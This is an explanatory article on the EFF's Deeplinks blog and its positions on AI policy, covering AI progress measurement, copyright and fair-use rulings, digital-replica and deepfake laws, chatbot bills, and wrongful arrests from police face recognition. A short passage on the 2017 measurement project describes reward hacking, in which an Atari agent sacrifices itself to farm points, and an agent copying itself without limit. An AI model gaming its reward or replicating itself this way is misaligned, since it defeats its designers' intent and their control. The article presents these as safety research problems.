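# EFF's Deeplinks blog and its civil-liberties stance on AI regulation

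## What Deeplinks is and how EFF first measured AI progress

Deeplinks is the blog of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit digital-rights organisation in San Francisco. EFF lobbies legislators, goes to court and builds privacy software such as Privacy Badger, a browser extension that blocks online trackers. AI is now one of the blog's main subjects, and EFF's staff write about copyright in training data, imitations of people's voices, police use of face recognition and the safety of the most powerful models. Above all, they want AI laws to address harms that have already come to light.

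EFF's money comes mostly from individuals. The organisation has more than 30,000 dues-paying members and receives less than 5% of its funding from corporate sponsors, according to *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (Guariglia, 2026), EFF's written testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee. The small corporate share matters because EFF sometimes argues on the same side as AI companies, for instance on copyright. Nicole Ozer is the executive director and the security expert Bruce Schneier sits on the board, according to *How Much Should We Worry?* (EFF, 2026), a notice for a panel at Harvard.

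Staff members sign the posts. *Help EFF Cut the AI Hype* (Jue, 2026), a membership appeal, describes the people behind EFF's AI work as technologists, activists and attorneys. Many posts draw on work done outside the blog. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) criticised the Trump administration's approach to AI safety and drew on an amicus brief (a filing by an outsider to a lawsuit) that EFF and its allies had written about the Pentagon's actions against the AI company Anthropic. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reported Guariglia's testimony on the day he gave it. In another post, EFF publicised a letter in which it, Just Futures Law and 140 other groups told the Department of Homeland Security to stop using AI in the immigration system.

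Other posts are themselves the policy document. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) addressed legislators who were weighing rules for the largest AI developers after a run of security breaches. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) followed two months later as a blog post under EFF's own name. EFF also relies on Deeplinks in formal statements, as when Guariglia's footnotes cite earlier posts to support what EFF asks of Congress. A post can therefore fairly be read as the organisation's position. It is also advocacy, and a post that reports a brief or a study is no stronger than its source.

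### EFF's test for AI rules

EFF claims that AI is a general-purpose tool and concludes on its AI issue page that rules should depend on who uses it, which product they use and how they use it. A language model can draft a letter or sift visa applications, and a rule about the model itself would treat both uses alike.

Tori Noble, Katharine Trendacosta and Kit Walsh explained the reasoning at more length in EFF's *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026). They argue that regulators who thought of encryption only as a way for criminals to hide their messages did enormous collateral damage to other users, such as dissidents hiding from a government. They expect the same mistake with AI unless lawmakers examine the effect of a particular tool, used by a particular body, in a specific context. The harms they list include biased decisions about housing and jobs, price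 collusion and mass surveillance. The benefits include scientific research, accessibility for people with disabilities and efforts to hold police to account. They oppose complete federal preemption, in which federal law would displace all state AI law, because it would block state protections against those harms.

When EFF identifies a harmful use of AI, it looks first to existing tools. Its issue page mentions pressure campaigns, privacy lawsuits and transparency measures. Where those fall short, EFF supports new laws that fit the actual problem. For example, in response to the fear that AI will speed up privacy violations, it proposes a general privacy statute covering all corporate surveillance and an end to the "data broker loophole", through which government agencies buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Neither measure is specific to AI, so the statute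 would also apply to a company that tracked people with older software.

EFF also considers how a rule would affect competition. In comments on the federal government's AI action plan, EFF argued that rules for generative AI should be narrow and proportionate to actual harms, and opposed licensing schemes because they would entrench the biggest companies. A large developer can afford a licence and the lawyers it requires, but a newcomer may not be able to. EFF drops its case-by-case approach only for government decisions about matters such as arrest, deportation or disability payments, from which it wants AI excluded.

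EFF wants AI law to target demonstrated harms, meaning harms that have already happened and been documented, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass casualties, very large damage or a loss of human control. In a two-page framework for legislators, EFF (2023) rejected the notion that AI regulation is needed to avoid catastrophe, arguing that existing laws often cover the harms people point to and that targeted legislation can deal with new ones.

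Arguments about catastrophic risk mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Legislators usually define them by the computing power or money used to train them, as California's SB 1047 did. Today's frontier models are a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing works. Guariglia told the subcommittee in June 2026 that five US companies were generally considered at the frontier, and that a model at the frontier that day would probably fall behind within a couple of months. A legal definition with a fixed threshold therefore goes out of date quickly.

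Waiting for documented harm lets a legislator see who did what, check whether a statute already covers it, and avoid banning harmless uses. The approach works less well for irreversible damage, since the first documented case may be the one the law should have prevented. How much weight that objection deserves depends on how likely such damage is, which depends partly on what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. In 2017 EFF set out to measure both their abilities and their rate of improvement.

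### The AI Progress Measurement project

EFF launched the AI Progress Measurement project, by Peter Eckersley, then its chief computer scientist, and Yomna Nasser, on 20 June 2017. In the Deeplinks launch post, *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was. The post also said that EFF wanted to know which types of AI it had to start engaging with "on legal, political, and technical safety fronts", and that policymakers should anticipate risks instead of playing catch-up.

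That can be consistent with a demand that laws address harms already shown, though the two may seem at odds. An organisation can watch a technology closely to learn where harm is likely and still want legislators to wait for evidence of it. Noble, Trendacosta and Walsh likewise accept that thinking ahead about bad uses helps people spot risks.

The project was a public notebook, a web page that mixes text, code and charts. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) sorted the field into a tree. The top level contains "problems", abilities worth learning, such as vision. A problem can have subproblems, such as classifying images. The next level contains "metrics", each usually tied to a test dataset, and under each metric are "measurements", the scores that particular systems obtained on particular dates. Tags compared the problems with human ability. The tag "agi",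 for artificial general intelligence, marked abilities that the majority of capable people have, and "super" marked what only the very best humans or whole organisations can do.

To fill the tree, the authors took results from blog posts, review articles and websites that had already collected scores, and turned to research papers when those ran out. They typed in some data by hand and gathered some with small programs. They asked contributors to prefer results at or near the best at the time, and to date each one by the first version of the paper that contained it. They admitted that they had not checked this for roughly their first hundred data points. The data has some inconsistencies, such as the Atari game Pitfall appearing twice under different spellings.

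In 2017 the notebook held 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements. Eckersley and Nasser counted 62 of the metrics, nearly half, as solved, but 46 of those were individual Atari 2600 games. Of the 58 problems, 34 had no metric at all, either because the notebook lacked one or because nobody had published one. The number of solved metrics depends heavily on what researchers find easy to score, and old video games are very easy because they keep a running score.

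The chart for ImageNet is more informative. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and between 2010 and 2017 it was the basis of an annual contest in image recognition. A system offers five guesses at the main object in each picture, and its error is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the label. The notebook recorded these results, leaving aside one entry from early 2015 that it marked as withdrawn:

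| Year | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | VGG | 7.4% |
| 2015 | MSRA | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SE-ResNet152 | 2.3% |

Error fell by more than 90% in seven years, halving about every two years on average. The 2011 system improved on its predecessor by about 2.5 percentage points, but AlexNet, a deep neural network, improved on that by more than nine points the following year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* bases its human comparison on an experiment with two people who had learned many of the categories, the better of whom had an error of 5.1%. By that measure, the systems in the table overtook people between 2014 and 2015, although AI Impacts cautions that sorting ImageNet pictures is not a popular human activity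 and that nobody knows how well a talented, well-trained person could do.

This is good evidence on the question EFF had asked. Image recognition had improved greatly, whatever the advertising of the time promised, and the improvement can be dated. EFF had reason to take notice because it was worried about cameras and face recognition.

The last rows are less reliable than the first. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that expert reviewers checked every remaining mistake two large models made on part of ImageNet and judged nearly half to be correct answers. The review covered newer models and used a different scoring method, so it can't be used to correct the 2017 figure. But it suggests that once error is very low, benchmark scores start to reflect the quality of the labels.

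### What the scores left out

A benchmark score describes how a system performs on a fixed task. It doesn't show who will deploy the system, on whom, or what happens to a person when it fails, and EFF's test for AI rules depends on those things. For example, under "Fairness and Debiasing" in the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser marked as solved the problem of training software to correct for certain statistical biases against groups, because researchers had published methods that equalised error rates between them. In the same section, they called biased decisions "severe and widespread" in criminal justice, education, insurance and lending. These statements could both be true, because a published method helps nobody until a court or a lender adopts it, and equal error rates are only one definition of fairness.

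They made a similar point about privacy, expecting many of the interesting problems to come from how people choose to apply the technology rather than from a lack of algorithmic progress.

Risk was even harder to measure. The notebook tagged 11 problems as safety problems and counted none as solved. Only one, the detection of pedestrians and other obstacles by self-driving cars, had any metrics, and the notebook did not yet include results for them. This lack of data is weak evidence about whether catastrophic risk is high or low.

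The list of problems has remained more relevant than the scores. One entry, detecting security flaws in software, had no metric. Eckersley and Nasser tagged it both "safety" and "unsafe" because they could not tell whether automated bug-finding would help defenders or attackers more. Nine years later, Guariglia told Congress that advances in AI had "dramatically reduced the skill required to find vulnerabilities" and urged the government to disclose the flaws it finds instead of hoarding them for surveillance.

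EFF later archived the notebook, with a notice that the project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since. The notice gives no reason. The authors had hoped for a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations, but in the project's FAQ Eckersley and Nasser conceded that "there are a tiny number of us and this is a large task". The project was not meant to settle when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and they declined to predict it.

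Trackers now combine many tests, since most single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on a single scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. They acknowledge that the scale still has most of the limits of single benchmarks, because developers can tune a model to a test without improving it overall, and benchmarks rarely aim to capture the complexities of the real world.

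### Eckersley's AI work at EFF and after

The measurement project brought EFF close to the people then building AI safety into a research field. Open Philanthropy, which has financed much of that field, recommended $199,000 for preliminary work at EFF, led by Eckersley, on policy questions raised by AI progress. The notebook acknowledges this support and thanks Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, along with Helen Toner, Katja Grace and Toby Ord. Its authors also held preparatory discussions with people at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk.

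Several of the safety entries come from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. One is reward hacking, in which a system collects points in a way its designers did not intend. Eckersley and Nasser give the example of the Atari game Road Runner, where a learning agent may kill itself on purpose to stay on the first level because it can score more there than on the second. Another is safe exploration, the problem of learning that an action is disastrous without ever taking it. "Sometimes, even doing something once is catastrophic", EFF's entry reads. A harm-first approach to law runs into the same difficulty. EFF's list also included the problem of how to stop an autonomous AI agent from copying itself without limit.

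Eckersley's other AI work at EFF was closer to ordinary policy advocacy. He co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report on how criminals, states and propagandists might exploit AI. EFF was one of the institutions behind it, along with OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The same year he wrote for EFF against Google's help with unaccountable military AI, and on how armed forces should plan for the technology. These pieces dealt with harms that had mostly not yet happened. In 2023 EFF rejected catastrophe as a ground for regulation, but that position is about legislation and is compatible with research of this kind.

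The rest of Eckersley's AI work came after he left EFF. His own biography, *About Peter Eckersley*, lists his later posts as first director of research at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, then visiting senior fellow at OpenAI and co-founder of the AI Objectives Institute. The Partnership, not EFF, published the 2019 report on risk assessment tools, the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The biography also lists as his own project, without crediting EFF, research on why powerful optimising systems need uncertainty in their ethical objectives, the subject of his paper on impossibility theorems in value alignment.

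## Legal argument: copyright, digital replicas and speech

Most of EFF's writing on AI law rests on statutes, precedents and the wording of bills. Readers can check these arguments against the texts, and courts sometimes settle them. Judges have now decided enough copyright cases to test what EFF has argued on the subject since 2023.

### Fair use and AI training

To train a generative model, a developer copies a great many works and runs the copies through a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text or reconstructs images well. Copying a protected work normally needs the owner's permission. Fair use is the main exception in US law, and a court decides whether it applies by weighing four factors:

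- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the work, since creative writing gets more protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

EFF argues that copying works to analyse them is fair use. In an April 2023 Deeplinks post, Kit Walsh compared training an image generator with building a search engine, which also has to copy whole works to index them. Courts had already accepted such copying. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of library books for a searchable index that displayed only short extracts. Copyright protects an author's particular expression but not facts, ideas or style, so on this view a model that learns how paintings tend to look does not take anything the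 painter's copyright protects.

Walsh added that the image generator Stable Diffusion held about four gigabytes of information drawn from some five billion pictures, or less than one byte per picture. The model can't contain copies of most of them. But that figure is an average, and the same year Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from the model, mostly of pictures that appeared many times in the data.

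EFF expects that requiring AI developers to pay for every work they train on would favour the biggest developers, as would government licensing of AI. It also expects that most of the money would go to big publishers and record labels rather than individual artists.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic had obtained its books. He found the training highly transformative and therefore fair use, and he also approved of Anthropic scanning printed books it had bought. But he held that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent central library was not fair use. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training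 Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The ruling supports EFF's position on analyzing works, but it does not protect a developer who takes books from a pirate site and keeps them.

*Kadrey v. Meta* is weaker support than the result suggests. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had brought no useful evidence of harm to their sales. He thought better-prepared plaintiffs would often win by proving market dilution. On this theory, a model trained on novels helps people produce so many competing novels that readers buy fewer of the originals, even if no new book copies a sentence from an old one. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create too many competing books. Legal reasoning can't determine whether dilution reduces sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited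 AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* says both judges decided only on the evidence before them.

In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress but does not bind the courts, concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It accepted dilution as a possible harm and wanted private licensing markets to develop without government intervention for now. Joe Mullin (2026) complained on Deeplinks that the Office had "severely bungled" fair use and put licensing ahead of users' rights. He made the remark in passing in a post about a different bill and did not rebut the report in detail.

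### The first appellate ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built an AI search engine for lawyers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that this was the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training.

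Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how Ross's program was trained. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". For thousands of the questions, the drafters used headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries by Westlaw's editors of the points of law in an opinion. The lower court had found that Ross infringed copyright in 2,243 of them. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions, and then showed customers only passages from the opinions themselves, which nobody owns.

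The case was a good test of EFF's argument because Ross copied the headnotes purely for analysis and never displayed them. EFF had joined the American Library Association and others in a brief to the court, listed among the September 2025 filings in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The judges were not persuaded, although they accepted that training was an intermediate step. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes them calling the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross was building a product for the same purpose as Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

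How much this matters for chatbots is in dispute. Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system was not generative, that headnotes are not very creative, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with the people suing them. A novelist therefore has a stronger claim than a headnote editor on the nature of the work, but will find it harder to prove that a chatbot replaces the novel. The court emphasised that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

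Rights holders are already relying on the Thomson Reuters ruling. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes their case on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, takes the opposite view. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A point of law may be such an idea, because a headnote that strays far from the judge's words risks misstating the law.

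The disagreement about licensing could have the largest effect. Mills reads the Third Circuit as holding that training is not fair use where a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licenses as harm. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner can always say that the user should have paid. If later courts follow Mills's reading, every licensing deal a large AI company signs will make it harder for a small one to claim fair use, as EFF fears. Rights holders answer that the deals show payment is practical, and that companies shouldn't get free material for products that threaten the livelihoods of the people who made it.

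Ross's history partly supports EFF's competition argument. The start-up closed in 2021, five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. But Ross had also copied a competitor's work to compete with it, and a law that excused this would also have drawbacks.

The same appeals court had held in April 2026 that UpCodes, which publishes building codes online, was probably making fair use of technical standards that governments had written into law, even though it reproduced them word for word. The law firm Sterne Kessler attributes the result to UpCodes' distinct purpose of telling people what the law is, and to the standards body's failure to prove that it had lost business. So purpose and market harm can matter more than the amount someone copies. Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that US courts had still not settled the training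 question by 5 November 2026.

### California's AB 412

AB 412, a California bill, would make developers of generative AI identify and disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. The version Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025 required developers to document the copyrighted material they knew they had used and to give owners a way to ask about their own works. EFF describes the duty more broadly in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, where Mullin (2026) takes it to mean a list of every registered work in the data.

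EFF called this an "impossible standard" from the start, in *California's A.B. 412* (Mullin, 2025), because of how copyright registration works. The Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works that a developer could compare with a dataset, and owners can register some works, such as proprietary software, without making a readable copy public. Web pages rarely make a work's copyright status clear. One photograph may be registered, the next may be free for anyone to use under a Creative Commons licence, and a story on a message board may not name its author.

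Mullin also objects to the range of people the bill would cover. The bill defines a "developer" as anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, including a hobbyist who adapts an existing one. Amendments exempted universities and government bodies, but not most other non-commercial projects. EFF expects small developers to give up. It also argues that copyright is a federal matter and that copyright owners already have no trouble suing.

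Supporters of the bill answer that an owner can't enforce a right without knowing whether a developer used the work. A lawsuit can force disclosure, but few illustrators can pay for one just to find out. EFF's point about the many court cases doesn't address this objection, because the people who sued already had some evidence or could afford to look for it.

"Impossible" is accurate for only some material. After the *Bartz* ruling, the parties compiled a list of nearly half a million registered books so that their owners could claim payment. This was feasible because books have titles, authors and standard numbers, and because Anthropic had lawyers and a great deal of money at stake. Nobody could do the same for billions of web images. A duty limited to works the developer already knows about would also be far lighter than the one EFF describes. California's AB 2013, which took effect in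 January 2026, is less demanding. It requires developers to provide a general summary of their training data, including whether any of it is copyrighted.

AB 412 stalled in 2025 when legislators made it a two-year bill, which kept it alive for the next year's session. Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, counted the delay as a win. In June 2026 the bill was before the State Senate's privacy committee, and EFF sent the committee a letter opposing it.

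### The NO FAKES Act

A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. Unlike copyright, which protects works, the bill would give everyone, famous or not, a federal property right over digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made imitations of their voice or likeness. A living person could license the right but not sell it outright. Heirs could keep it for up to seventy years after the person's death if they went on using it.

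The bill would also require online services to take down a replica after receiving a valid notice. The 2025 text adds a requirement that some services use digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file, to stop the same material from reappearing. Companies could be liable for products whose main purpose is making unauthorised replicas. The bill includes exceptions for news, documentaries, biography, commentary, criticism, satire and parody.

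Corynne McSherry objected to the 2024 text in a Deeplinks post that August. She thought the right was too broad and lasted too long, and warned that record labels and studios could pressure performers into licensing it away, which might leave artists with less control under a law meant to protect them. She also worried about the exceptions because a speaker might have to go to court to rely on them, which would be hard for a parodist who cannot afford a lawyer. A person whose video was removed would have fewer ways to get it back than under the existing copyright takedown system.

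EFF liked the 2025 text even less. In June 2025 Katharine Trendacosta criticised its filtering duty, its new liability for toolmakers and its procedure for identifying anonymous users on little more than an accusation. The filtering objection is persuasive because the bill's exceptions depend on why someone reposts a clip. A fingerprint can match a clip that has already been reported, but it can't show whether the person reposting it means to deceive viewers or to criticise the deception.

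Performers base their case on harm that has already happened, which is the kind EFF wants AI law to address. In 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song imitating the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and it was played millions of times before streaming services removed it. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the major record labels support the bill. They argue that legal protection now varies by state, and that an imitation has spread widely by the time a lawsuit ends. EFF prefers existing law on publicity rights, fraud and defamation, or a narrower statute. That position addresses the claim that fakes are lawful today, but not the complaint that lawsuits are too slow.

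The 2025 bill went to the Judiciary committees of both chambers. Like every bill in this Congress, it lapses in January 2027 unless it becomes law by then.

### Election deepfakes

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two similar laws on election deepfakes, and courts have ruled on them. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label certain deceptive content about candidates and elections. AB 2839 banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content and applied even to people who only passed it on.

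EFF (2024) argued that both laws probably violated the First Amendment, which protects a good deal of false speech. It objected that AB 2839 would burden websites and newspapers that had no part in making a video and might not know it was fake. It also argued that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged AB 2839 in court. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law in October 2024. Satirists could avoid the ban by adding a label, but the required lettering was so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck AB 2839 down on First Amendment grounds and held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.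 EFF had predicted both results and, for AB 2839, the First Amendment ground. The Section 230 argument would be harder to use against NO FAKES, a federal bill, because Congress can write exceptions to its own statutes.

### Chatbots and "accuracy"

In 2026 EFF applied the same reasoning to what people may ask a chatbot and what it may answer. The CHATBOT Act, which senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would require a parent-controlled family account for children under 13 and a parent's consent for teenagers. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that providers would have to offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations, and that a 17-year-old needs no such permission to borrow a library book. EFF also expects the bill to lead to age checks for adults, because a provider could be liable if it had reason to believe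 a user was a minor. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* says the duties apply when a provider knows a user's age, which would create less pressure to check. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that adults would lose the anonymity that the First Amendment protects. The technology think tank ITIF calls the bill flawed but likes its emphasis on parents, who can adapt controls to their own child in a way that a general ban can't.

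The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI "accuracy" in July. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) summarises the argument, companies advertise their models as giving the best answer they can, so steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deception. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, reply that this would make the government the judge of truth. They add that the FTC has no power to override state laws such as Colorado's on automated decisions, and that a vague standard would let officials pressure companies into adopting the administration's views. They also call the policy a prior restraint, a term lawyers usually reserve for orders that forbid speech in advance. Their vagueness objection is stronger, since the FTC concedes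 that it may be hard to say what counts as "bias". TechFreedom, a think tank, points out that the FTC has never policed the balance of encyclopedias or cable news, although both promise balance. EFF still wants the agency to pursue real deception, such as false claims about what a product does.

Arguments like these can change a bill before it reaches a court. In April 2026 EFF criticised the GUARD Act, a federal bill to keep minors away from some AI systems, because its definition of a chatbot included any system whose replies were not fully written in advance. The wording alone showed that the bill would cover homework tools and AI-assisted search engines. By mid-May legislators had narrowed it to "AI companions", systems that simulate a personal relationship, though Mullin still objected to its age checks.

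Only data could show how many teenagers such companions harm, or whether giving parents access to the transcripts would protect more of them than it endangered. EFF accepts that the reports of harm, including cases of self-harm, are serious, but its reading of the bill isn't evidence of how common such harm is. EFF also expects small developers to abandon their projects under AB 412 and platforms to remove lawful videos under NO FAKES. Both are plausible responses to legal risk, but these predictions also need to be tested against data. AB 2839 might have provided some evidence about over-removal, but Mendez suspended most of it less than a month after Newsom signed it.

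## Observation of systems in use: face recognition, policing and government AI

American police have used face recognition for more than a decade, so arguments about it can draw on specific people's experiences. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits by people police arrested by mistake. EFF also files public records requests for police departments' emails, policies and software settings.

### From a face match to an arrest

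A face recognition search begins with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that often comes from a security camera. Software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for each photograph in a reference database, which may hold mugshots or driving licence photos. Clearview AI, a private company, offers police billions of pictures, many copied from the web. The software returns a list of candidates, usually ranked by similarity. *AB 1814 (Ting)* (2024), a staff analysis of a bill for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, calls these "possible matches". An officer or analyst then decides which candidate, if any, to pursue.

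A face recognition similarity score is easy to mistake for the probability that two photographs show the same person. In 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, after a database flagged him as a 93% match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant 300 miles away, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The score measures how similar the software rates the two photographs. The probability that they show the same person also depends on whether the culprit is in the database. If he isn't, the search can still return the people who look most like him.

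Officers are therefore supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence, but three police forces did not do so in the case of Kimberlee Williams. Yu and Wessler describe her case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a camera image to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photo.

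The investigator told police in the first county that face recognition had identified Williams, but didn't say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first investigation. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked similar and obtained warrants without telling the court about the face search. Nobody checked whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland, or investigated the name on a fraudulent cheque. In June 2021 guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants during a routine identity check while Williams was helping her daughter with a food delivery. She spent six months in jail and lost her job before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

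More accurate software would not necessarily prevent such arrests. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run a face recognition search on the photo from a suspect's fake ID, and Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that the search had also included the surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief conceded that the face on a fake ID need not belong to the person carrying it, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Lipps first appeared in a North Dakota court on 31 October 2025, but the detective on the case did not know she was in the state until 5 December, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

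Yu and Wessler count 14 publicly known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, most of them of Black people. In at least seven, police put the software's match in a photo lineup and a witness picked that person. The software had selected someone who looked like the suspect, and the witness then picked the same person for the same reason, so the witness's identification added little evidence.

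These cases show that the harm occurs and how, but not how often, because many people never learn that police used the technology on them. A rough estimate is possible for Detroit, where police ran about 125 searches a year, almost entirely on Black men, according to press coverage quoted in the committee's analysis. If that average held from mid-2019 to early 2023, Detroit police made some 450 searches and at least three wrongful arrests. That rate is worrying, but it comes from one city and a handful of cases. The cases also provide no comparison with older methods. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned, so police without face recognition would still arrest innocent people.

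### California's AB 1814

The problem with lineups was one of EFF's main reasons for opposing AB 1814, a 2024 California bill by Assemblymember Phil Ting. The bill barred police from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for an arrest, a search or a warrant. EFF objected that police could meet this standard by showing a witness a lineup built on the match. Police departments and vendors already professed the same rule, and the committee's staff thought the Constitution probably required it. EFF also feared that the bill would make things worse by expressly allowing searches of third-party databases such as Clearview AI's, which major California departments had pledged not to use.

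In an earlier post, EFF complained that the bill gave people no usable right to sue and did not require police to disclose their searches. The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2024 allowed damages of up to $25,000 for a false arrest, plus legal fees. It still required no logs or reports, so a wrongly arrested person might never discover the grounds for a claim.

Ting called AB 1814 a modest step. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras had expired in January 2023, leaving the state with no limits on police use of the technology, and the bill would still have let cities ban it. The Assembly passed the bill 70 to 0, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 1814 (Ting)*, but it did not pass the Senate. EFF and dozens of other groups had campaigned against it.

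A federal ruling from November 2026 supports EFF's view that the rule already existed. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque, though he was not at the bank when someone presented it. Judge S. Chad Meredith let his lawsuit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy also treated matches only as leads. If so, he was jailed despite both the policy and the constitutional rule, though his constitutional claim may help him win damages.

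Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a face match and a lineup in which the victim picked her photo. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that a judge dismissed her suit that year. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, who was also wrongly arrested, Detroit had agreed that officers may not seek a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. Indiana has a similar law. Such rules close the gap that EFF found in AB 1814, but EFF still regards them as half-measures.

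### Accuracy and the case for a ban

EFF wants to end all government use of face recognition, and more than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using it. False arrests are only part of EFF's case. EFF argues in *Stop this dangerous bill that would normalize face surveillance in California* that people can't leave their faces at home or replace them like a stolen ID. Police could use the technology to identify protesters or track people who visit a doctor. Greater accuracy would make such surveillance more effective.

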